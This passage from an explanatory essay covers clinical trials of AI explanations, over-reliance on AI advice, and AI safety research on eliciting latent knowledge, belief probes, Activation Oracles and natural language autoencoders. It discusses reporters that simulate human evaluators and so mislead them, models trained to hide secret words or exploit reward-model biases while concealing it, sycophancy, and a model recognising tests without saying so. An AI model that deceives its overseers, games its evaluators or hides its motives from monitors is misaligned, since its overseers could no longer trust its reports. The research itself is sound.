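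Suermondt and Cooper also call the difference in the ratings of the network significant, although its p-value of 0.10 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Everyone used the same network, but people with explanations found fault with it more often, perhaps because they could see how many possibilities it left out. If the difference is real, it may be the trial's most encouraging result, because physicians would need to do this kind of checking to catch a program's errors.

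The trial could not show whether participants would catch wrong diagnoses, because Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, to avoid misleading the participants. They acknowledged that a better score therefore meant closer agreement with the computer. A program that made ALARM more persuasive could have produced the same improvement. The added confidence was harmless in these cases, but it would be dangerous in a case that ALARM got wrong. Suermondt and Cooper's first question for future research was whether explanations in such cases would create "false confidence in incorrect conclusions" or help users reject them.

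### A trial with trauma cases

Kyrimi and Marsh's three-level method lists the important findings and then traces their effects. Its developers also tested it with 16 clinicians, who saw ten cases of injured patients at risk of coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly. The clinicians gave a first impression of each case, then saw the network's prediction, with an explanation in half the cases. The network was again right about every patient.

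The explanations resembled the clinicians' own reasoning. In 71% of responses, the explanation included at least half of the factors the clinician had named as important. But the explanations did not increase the clinicians' trust in the predictions, and the computer's output did not change what they planned to do next. The developers suggest that the explanations made little difference because the clinicians were so experienced and the cases were so close to what they expected.

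The trial did find one effect on judgement. When patients had coagulopathy, clinicians rated it more likely if they had seen an explanation than if they had seen only the prediction (p = 0.048). A helpful explanation should also have made them rate it less likely in patients without it. The developers tested for this, reported a p-value of 0.98, and concluded that there was no evidence of an effect. If the test was one-sided, as the hypothesis suggests, a value so close to 1 means that explanations raised the ratings for these patients too, about as clearly as for the patients with coagulopathy. In that case, explanations made clinicians more inclined to suspect coagulopathy whether or not the patient had it, and didn't help them tell who did.

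### When the advice is wrong

Neither trial answers Suermondt and Cooper's question, but researchers have studied it with other kinds of AI advice. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises that result and also reports a test in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got explanations in ordinary language.

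| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62% | 65% |

People with explanations made more correct decisions because they followed more of the correct advice, but they were no better at catching errors. The small fall in the second row could be due to chance, and since each person saw only about four wrong recommendations, the study could have missed a modest change in either direction. Both groups would have done better by always following the system, which was right in 75% of cases.

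The system assessed each car twice, once from photographs and once from its specifications, and some participants saw both assessments as well as the combined advice. When the two agreed, people who saw them followed correct advice more often than those who did not (80.0% against 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). When the two disagreed, seeing them made no difference to people's decisions. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate either way. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The participants may have made the same error as a doctor who counts a radiologist's report and a letter repeating it as two pieces of evidence.

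Explanations did less well in an experiment on real entries to a competition for social projects, described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Evaluators made better decisions when they had only an AI system's recommendation. When it came with a written rationale, they followed it more often, but their decisions were no better than without AI. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance, and *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved reliance.

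The wider evidence is just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. The interventions tested, such as adding explanations, improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, concludes that people perform better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but only slightly better than with unexplained advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The small average gain may not reflect better judgement, because performance also improves when people simply follow a mostly accurate system more often.

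### How doctors respond

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. Doctors might be better at noticing errors in their own field. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian clinicians ten Covid cases each, with a prediction of whether the patient needed to be in hospital. Five of the ten predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be. Every case came with three explanations: a Bayesian network, a chart of Shapley values and a decision tree.

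The clinicians agreed with 86% of the ten predictions, five of which were wrong. Even if they accepted all five correct predictions, they must have accepted at least 3.6 of the wrong ones on average. *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI* (Orłowska, 2024), a thesis on the same experiment, gives the results for each person. Two clinicians agreed with every prediction, including the five wrong ones. Even the most sceptical agreed with seven, and so accepted at least two wrong ones.

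Bergomi and colleagues regard this as a sign of over-reliance, but the experiment cannot show that the explanations caused it, because nobody saw the predictions without them. The five correct predictions also came first, which may have made the clinicians less suspicious of the rest. Some of the errors were debatable too. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that many of these patients were borderline cases. The clinicians rated the Bayesian network the least understandable of the three explanations and the least helpful for the decision.

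Doctors may not notice how an explanation affects them. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared types of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with a simulated assistant about as accurate as an expert. The type of explanation changed both their diagnostic performance and their trust, even when they were unaware of it. Surveys that ask physicians which explanations help them could therefore be misleading.

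Other doctors rely on the computer too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists could change their decisions after seeing an AI system's advice. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only 139 times (10%). In the 569 cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 487 times (86%). The AI was right in 71% of these 1,953 disagreements, so the dermatologists would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more often.

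British general practitioners were similarly reluctant. In a study that Rago and colleagues describe, doctors who saw the QCancer tool's estimates reversed their decisions about referring patients only 3% of the time, although the changed decisions were closer to official guidelines. A later study added a chart showing how much each of the patient's features contributed to the estimate, but the chart increased neither doctors' trust in the tool nor their use of it.

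A persuasive explanation might therefore have helped the dermatologists, but it would probably have made things worse for the clinicians who accepted most of the wrong predictions about Covid patients. Relying more on advice is useful only if the advice is more accurate than the person receiving it, and even then it doesn't help that person recognise when the advice is wrong.

### When explanations expose errors

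Some studies do report better judgement with explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect advice. Explanations improved their overall performance, a combined measure of accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring.

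Whether an explanation helps seems to depend mostly on whether people can check it against something they know or can see. Mishra and colleagues make this point, drawing on earlier work by Fok and Weld. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' study could read how the system had valued a car, but this gave them no new evidence about the car. By contrast, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied AI advice on how far a cancer has spread, and radiologists could compare one type of explanation with individual lesions on the scan. This helped them find errors about particular lesions, but not errors in how the system had combined the lesions into a stage. They put the most trust in a different type of explanation, which resembled their own clinical reasoning.

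The form of a written explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study in which Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists advice from a language model. The radiologists diagnosed most accurately, and relied on the advice more appropriately, when it included step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A plausible reason is that doctors can find a mistake in a single step of reasoning, but have little to check in a bare list.

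The cancer network shows what a checkable explanation could look like. Suppose a developer has typed 0.5 instead of 0.05 for the cancer risk of smokers in heavy pollution. For such a patient with a positive X-ray, the network now gives an 82% probability of cancer instead of the correct 19%. A doctor who orders a biopsy at 20% would therefore order one because of a typing error. Here are two explanations the doctor might read:

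- "Smoking, heavy pollution and the positive X-ray all make lung cancer more likely."
- "The positive X-ray raises the probability of lung cancer from 50% to 82%."

Both explanations are faithful to what the network computed. The first would only make the 82% seem well supported. The second lets the doctor see that something is wrong, because it implies that half of all smokers in polluted areas have lung cancer.

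An explanation can also help when the doctor knows something that is not included in the network. Suppose the breathless smoker with the positive X-ray has just had pneumonia, which can also cloud an X-ray but is not in the network. If the explanation gives what the probability would be without the X-ray, the doctor can use that figure instead.

Faithfulness matters even when the conclusion is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people, some of whom received correct advice with incorrect explanations. They picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations, and this affected how they performed the task after they stopped working with the AI. A test that scored only whether they accepted the advice would have missed this harm.

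*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that people over-rely on advice less if they have to form their own judgement before seeing it. Letting them decide when to see it may not be enough. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who could ask for advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, than people who always saw it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

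In both trials of Bayesian networks, the clinicians recorded their own assessment of each case before they saw the computer's, which gave them an independent judgment to compare with it. In an operating theatre, ALARM's probabilities might be on the screen from the start. An anaesthetist would then have no independent diagnosis, and could find it harder to notice when the network was wrong.

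## What changes when the beliefs are learned and nobody named the variables?

If a doctor doubts one of ALARM's probabilities, someone can find the variable by name in the network and recompute the answer without a suspect reading. Nobody can do this with a language model, because its internal variables have no names.

### What the explainer loses

All the methods so far rely on things that a Bayesian network provides automatically:

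| | Bayesian network | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Someone chose and named each one | Many thousands of numbers, none of them named |
| Stored knowledge | A table of probabilities for each variable | Weights that researchers can read, but that do not state the probability of anything |
| Belief about a question | An exact posterior | No agreed place to look it up |
| Method of inference | The laws of probability | Known arithmetic at each step, but an unknown overall method |

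Researchers can read every weight and activation in a model, change any of them, and rerun the model from the same starting state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call this "perfect low-level access", which nobody has for a human brain. But after editing an activation, researchers usually don't know which number to check, whereas they would after removing the X-ray from the cancer network.

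A language model's output probabilities are only for the next word. After "New Orleans is in", it gives "Louisiana" a high probability, which reflects how people write as well as where the city is. Asking the model directly for a probability doesn't produce a posterior either. In the cancer network, a 24.4% probability of cancer guarantees a 75.6% probability of no cancer, but *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models' reported probabilities did not satisfy the basic axioms behind such rules.

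### What would count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model should know the answer, most of the beliefs are true.
- *Coherence*: the beliefs fit together, so a strong belief that Paris is in France goes with a weak belief that it is not. Rewording a sentence makes no difference.
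- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the beliefs works for every subject, from cities to arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on the beliefs to produce its output. If researchers edit the activations so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

A Bayesian network meets the last three criteria by construction, so only its accuracy is in doubt. With a neural network, testing one criterion alone can easily mislead. Azaria and Mitchell trained a *probe*, a small separate model that reads activations and outputs whether a statement is true, on statements that contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Testing coherence alone can also mislead, because "most Westerners believe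 this" is about as coherent a property as "this is true". Use is hard to test because a model needs true beliefs both to inform people and to deceive them.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four criteria with probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed their behaviour. The same direction worked across subjects if the training data were diverse. Coherence was only moderate, so these beliefs may not combine as probabilities should.

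One can also look for beliefs in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reasoned that if a model has a belief about a case, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about that case. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case they requested 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They assumed that for a yes-or-no decision

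log odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log odds of z

where z is the belief, and a and b are constants fitted for each question. They then inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. The probabilities that capable models stated were also fairly good measurements of z.

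This is good evidence that the word "belief" is useful for describing capable models, at least for yes-or-no questions. But the belief that z measures may not be the model's own. A model that always gave the answers a human evaluator would expect could be just as consistent across all 16 prompts, and z would then measure what the evaluator would believe.

### The diamond and the camera

*Latent knowledge* is information that a model holds and uses but does not necessarily report. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, made the problem of eliciting it well known. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* takes the camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches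 through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a perfect fake. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

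To make the problem precise, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with their own Bayesian network. Say the human's network gives theft a probability of 1%, and gives a thief a one-in-1,000 chance of faking the picture perfectly. Once the human sees the diamond on the screen, their probability of theft drops to about one in 100,000. The predictor has followed the plan step by step, and its network might put the probability of theft at 99%, even though it and the human expect the same video.

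The two networks may have different variables. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's has one for every point in space, recording what is there. This is an *ontology mismatch*, in which a model's internal concepts do not correspond to human ones. In this example, we can translate by finding the point where the diamond is and checking which of the human's values includes it, but for a real model nobody would know the translation rule in advance.

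Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* applies the rule and reports what the predictor's network implies. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they would answer as follows:

| Case | What the camera shows | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
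|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | Yes | No | No |
| A complicated plan fakes the picture perfectly | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

Developers can train the reporter only on cases like the first three, where people know what happened. Both reporters get all of these right, so their scores don't favour the translator. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistakes.

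Christiano and colleagues expect real models to use a messy mixture of rules of thumb, deduction and other methods, rather than one large Bayesian network. The network is one of several simple test cases they considered. In their approach, one person proposes a training method and another looks for any conceivable model on which it would fail. By this standard, a method that cannot get honest answers from a tidy network has failed, however real models work. They also doubt that a messier model would be any easier to make honest.

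### A remedy and its counterexample

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

One prize-winner, Sam Marks, proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief hides the theft by raising a screen, which shows a film of the diamond, in front of the camera. The screen goes up faster in each of ten attempts, and in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator gives almost the same answers about them, but the human simulator reports a theft in the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little.

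The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the activations but greatly changes what they mean. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply between similar activations, and the penalty could favour the human simulator. The remedy works only if similar activations represent similar situations, and nobody can check that without already knowing what the activations represent.

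### What the 2026 theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the worry about the two reporters into a theorem. They describe training with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions (here, the model's answers) and for the score the model is trained to raise. In one example, a model reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so the diagram cannot have an arrow from sunshine to the score.

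They call an answer y to a question about a variable Y *honest* if

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′

where the probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world. An honest answer is thus the model's best guess, without any indication of how sure it is. For the breathless smoker with the positive X-ray it would be "no cancer", which, like the most probable explanation, leaves out the 24% chance of cancer.

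Friedl and colleagues show that rewarding true answers can work if a model is capable enough and its observations settle the question. Its best guess is then always correct, so the honest answer is also the true one. The cancer network doesn't meet this demanding condition, because no combination of smoking, pollution, X-ray and breathlessness makes cancer certain.

The problem comes from the evaluator, the person or process that scores the answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that earns the best possible score will repeat them and so be dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect. Even if the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator and would repeat those mistakes.

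The proof compares two goals a model could have, giving true answers and giving the answers the evaluator would give. As long as the evaluator is always right, both goals lead to the same answers. A model with the second goal therefore gets a perfect score, and a training method that doesn't favor one perfect-scoring model over another may produce it. If the evaluator is later wrong, the model will give the same wrong answers.

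The title overstates the result. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. It also assumes that the method treats equally scoring solutions alike. Real training favours some of these solutions over others, and developers could inspect a model's activations as well as its answers. The proof doesn't cover methods that use such differences to select an honest model.

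Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers share the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. These assumptions make the problem easier by ruling out ontology mismatch. Yet even when "diamond" clearly refers to a shared variable, feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty. If the model has no variable that corresponds to the diamond, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

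### Translations that merely fit the labels

Even if training could rule out the human simulator and force the reporter to read its answers from the predictor's own beliefs, the reporter could still read the wrong belief. Training searches the activations for something that matches the labels on a set of sentences. In every case that people can label, "the diamond is on the pedestal" is true exactly when "the camera will show a convincing picture of the diamond" is true. So a reporter gets a perfect score if it judges the first sentence by the predictor's belief about the second. It then accurately reports what the predictor believes about the camera instead of what it believes about the diamond.

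Some wrong matches are coincidences, and more labels will remove them. If a predictor had a million independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be on or off, about 1,000 would match ten labels by luck, and only about one would match 20. A reporter can also combine features, which gives it far more candidates to choose from. But more labels won't rule out the belief about the camera, because the two sentences differ only in cases that people would get wrong.

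Logic provides a general version of this argument. Any consistent set of statements is true under some interpretation, so a wrong translation can still make all the labelled answers come out true. The probe that failed on negated sentences is a real example, since what it detected matched truth only on the kind of statement in its training data.

This problem doesn't arise with a Bayesian network, because its builder decided which variable "lung cancer" refers to. People who translate between human languages can ask speakers of both whether a translation is right, but the reporter gets corrections only from the human side. One suggested remedy is to train the reporter on the judgements of researchers who have worked out what particular parts of the predictor represent, but this requires that researchers can work that out reliably.

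### Why some researchers expect honest answers anyway

None of these arguments shows that training will usually go wrong. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, and reporting its location may be simpler than modelling how a person would interpret the video. Christiano and colleagues themselves thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer hard ones honestly.

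*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for this view. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. When researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, the strong model avoids some of the weaker one's errors, as if it had learned the intended task instead of copying, but it repeats others. Models also learn to agree with users who are wrong, because agreeing is a simple rule that often earns a high score. Simplicity therefore favours honesty only where honesty is the simpler rule, and translating the predictor's concepts could become very complicated if they are far from human ones.

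Another hope is that developers can make a model honest early in training, while its concepts are still simple, and that later updates will be too small to make switching to dishonesty worthwhile. The Alignment Research Center describes this as a common view among machine learning researchers. The center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, quite different way of predicting alongside the first. The reporter then has to learn a whole new translation at once, and simulating a human may be easier for that part.

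Harris and colleagues tried to train models to generalise beyond a flawed evaluator. In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's one-digit addition was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for wrongly accepting one. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers tested the model with prompts describing an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a case it had never encountered. It accepted 22% of wrong sums on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions.

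That is a large improvement, though three of the nine training runs failed. The test was also easier than it sounds, because training had included many evaluators who rewarded honesty. Whenever accepting a wrong sum earned less than 1 point, rejecting it was already the best answer. The prize results discuss a similar proposal, to train on a series of better and better evaluators. The counterexample is a model that learns to simulate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the series, because even that evaluator could miss the most skilful tampering.

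Honest answers may also be more stable. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the activations changed deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. They used moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, so the result may not apply to a human simulator, whose wrong answers come from a consistent method and need not be unstable.

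*Spilling the Beans* (2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained a model to admit, when asked, whether its previous answer was true. One test used questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, so the researchers could reasonably treat that answer as its belief. When they trained the model to make admissions that matched this belief but contradicted the facts, much of the honesty carried over to new situations. It mostly failed to carry over when the admissions matched the facts but contradicted the belief.

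This suggests that a model can learn a general rule of saying what it believes, as the optimists' argument requires. But it also makes the choice of labels more important. In hard cases, people may give a wrong label when the model's belief is correct. The label then contradicts that belief, as the factual admissions did in the first version of the test, and might make the model less honest in the same way.

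Researchers can study the problem safely by using questions whose answers they know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets of this kind, along with models trained to make errors, so that researchers can test whether a method recovers what a model knows when its output is wrong. Because these tests use questions that people can check, anyone who relies on the method beyond them has to assume that it generalises, just as developers have to assume that the reporter does.

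## How are a model's internal states put into words today, and are the words true?

Researchers now train separate models to read a neural network's activations. The simplest, a probe, outputs a number for one yes-or-no question. Newer ones write sentences, which can cover far more but are harder to check.

### Probes

To build a probe for belief, researchers run a model on statements they know to be true or false and record its activations at one layer. They then fit a formula that turns the activations into a probability:

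P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one for each activation) and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, to make the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

Probes can score very well on cases like those they learned from. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reviews work on probes that detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. These probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999, where the score is the chance that a deceptive response gets a higher reading than an honest one. Guessing would score 0.5. But the probes also reacted to text that was merely about deception. The lies in these tests were also visible in the model's input and output text, so an attentive reader could have caught them without a probe.

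Parrack and colleagues therefore measured how much a probe helps a monitor that already has the transcript. It helped little, and it made the monitor worse on one dataset where the transcript alone was enough to judge. Kretschmar and colleagues tested detectors on seven kinds of lie, and every detector did worst when the transcript alone could not reveal the lie. Probes do better when researchers match them to a particular kind of deception, but an overseer rarely knows in advance which kind to expect. These results, along with the earlier probe's failure on negated sentences, suggest that current probes are least reliable when an overseer most needs them.

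A probe can also detect information that the model hardly uses. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". Some features of its activations respond strongly to one name when that name is the right answer. With 15 of these features removed at once, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features mostly kept responding, but their effect on the answer became much weaker. A probe trained on such a feature could therefore keep giving confident readings even when the feature had little effect on the model's answer.

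### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model, the one they want to understand. It then works as follows:

1. Researchers run the target on some text and record its activations.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
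3. As the oracle processes each placeholder, they add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length: h + |h| × v / |v|.
4. The oracle writes its answer in the usual way.

Training makes the correct answer more probable, so it requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a hidden instruction the target had received, such as to act like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest were questions about which words came just before or after the source of the activations, and any text can supply those answers.

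The main tests asked for information that was not in the text. In one, researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle for the word, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

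The oracle can recover a secret that a model was trained to keep, but it named the wrong word about four times in five. It was also not trained to express uncertainty, so an overseer who did not know the secret could not tell a good answer from a guess. Talking to the model can work as well or better. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the best such method beat the oracle. Denamganaï also cites AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, in which tools that only converse with a model did better than tools that read its activations, such as Activation Oracles.

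Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether oracles can detect harmful fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous extreme-sports tips, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave each model a harmless prompt, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned one, and had the oracle describe the difference. A second AI system read the description and guessed what the training had done.

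The oracle's guesses scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as those from an earlier method that needed adjusting for each task. A score of 2 means that the guess identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance. Higher scores require identifying a more general problem with the model. An auditor could use the guesses to decide where to look, but they did not establish that the model was dangerous. There may have been little more to find, since only one of the six models misbehaved outside the subject it was trained on.

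### Models that explain their own computations

An oracle's training questions are mostly about text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead ask about the computation, and get the right answers by experiment:

| Question | How the researchers find the answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of input produces this pattern of activations? | Run the target on many inputs and choose the description that best predicts where the pattern appears |
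| What would the output be if this activation were different? | Replace it with an activation from another sentence and rerun the target |
| What would the answer be without this part of the prompt? | Delete that part and rerun the target |

For the second question, researchers might give the target model the sentence "Paris is the capital of", replace one of its activations with the one from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The third question applies INSITE's method to a prompt, leaving out part of the prompt instead of a finding. The explainer, a fine-tuned copy of the target, learns to predict the results of these experiments without running them.

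In one test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right:

| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Replacing an activation | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
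| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers chose the questions so that about half the answers would change. Asking an ordinary model why it gave an answer is therefore a poor way to find out whether a hint influenced it, but training the model on experiments helps a great deal.

Li, Guo and colleagues interpret the gap between the two trained explainers as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But the gap may reflect how similar the explainer is to the model it describes. Llama-3-8B described patterns in its close relative Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse at describing complete sets of activations, scoring at best 34 out of 100, compared with 50 for Llama-3.1-8B.

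Self-explanation also needs little data. With under 1% of the training examples, the explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on the description task. Its answers can still be wrong, and the researchers recommend validating them with real experiments when the stakes are high. An overseer can easily check an answer about the hint by deleting the hint and running the model again.

### Natural language autoencoders

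Both of these methods train on correct answers, so researchers can only train them on questions they can already answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that doesn't need correct answers, the natural language autoencoder (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* receives one activation vector (the list of numbers at one layer for one word or part of a word) and describes it in four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and tries to rebuild the numbers.

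Each round of training has four steps:

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers take an activation vector h from it.
2. The verbaliser writes several alternative descriptions of h.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate ĥ.
4. The training program measures the error |h − ĥ|². It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that led to smaller errors.

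The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector, and 1 is perfect.

Untrained copies write nonsense about activations, so the verbaliser first learns from summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sees only the text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in it. The verbaliser therefore starts out writing what an outside reader would infer, much like the human simulator. The main training then rewards it only for helping to rebuild the activations, with a penalty if its writing drifts. The score is 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

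These descriptions have helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. That led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

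Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random points in each response, and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were flagged on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, the method flagged two responses out of 50, both from conversations about designing evaluations. The share of flagged responses tended to fall when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They warn that this rate is useful only for comparisons; a rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

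The hardest test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with access to the autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed only some of the individual biases, not the motive.

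### How many claims are false?

Descriptions from autoencoders often include invented details. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the text and found false ones at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat throughout training.

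Denamganaï's review reports worse results from other researchers. Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and had a language model judge whether each claim was plausible. The share of plausible claims fell from 21% after initial preparation to 7.6% at the end of training. Blank and colleagues found that nearly every description contained at least one claim that the surrounding text contradicted. These studies used different models and measures, and a plausible claim may still be false, so the results cannot be combined into a single error rate. None found that training with the standard method made the descriptions more accurate.

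The reconstruction error helps explain why false details survive. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle still helps the reconstructor by identifying the subject as Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim increased the error more than removing a false one. But false claims on the right subject also helped more than unrelated ones. These differences appeared only on average and were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

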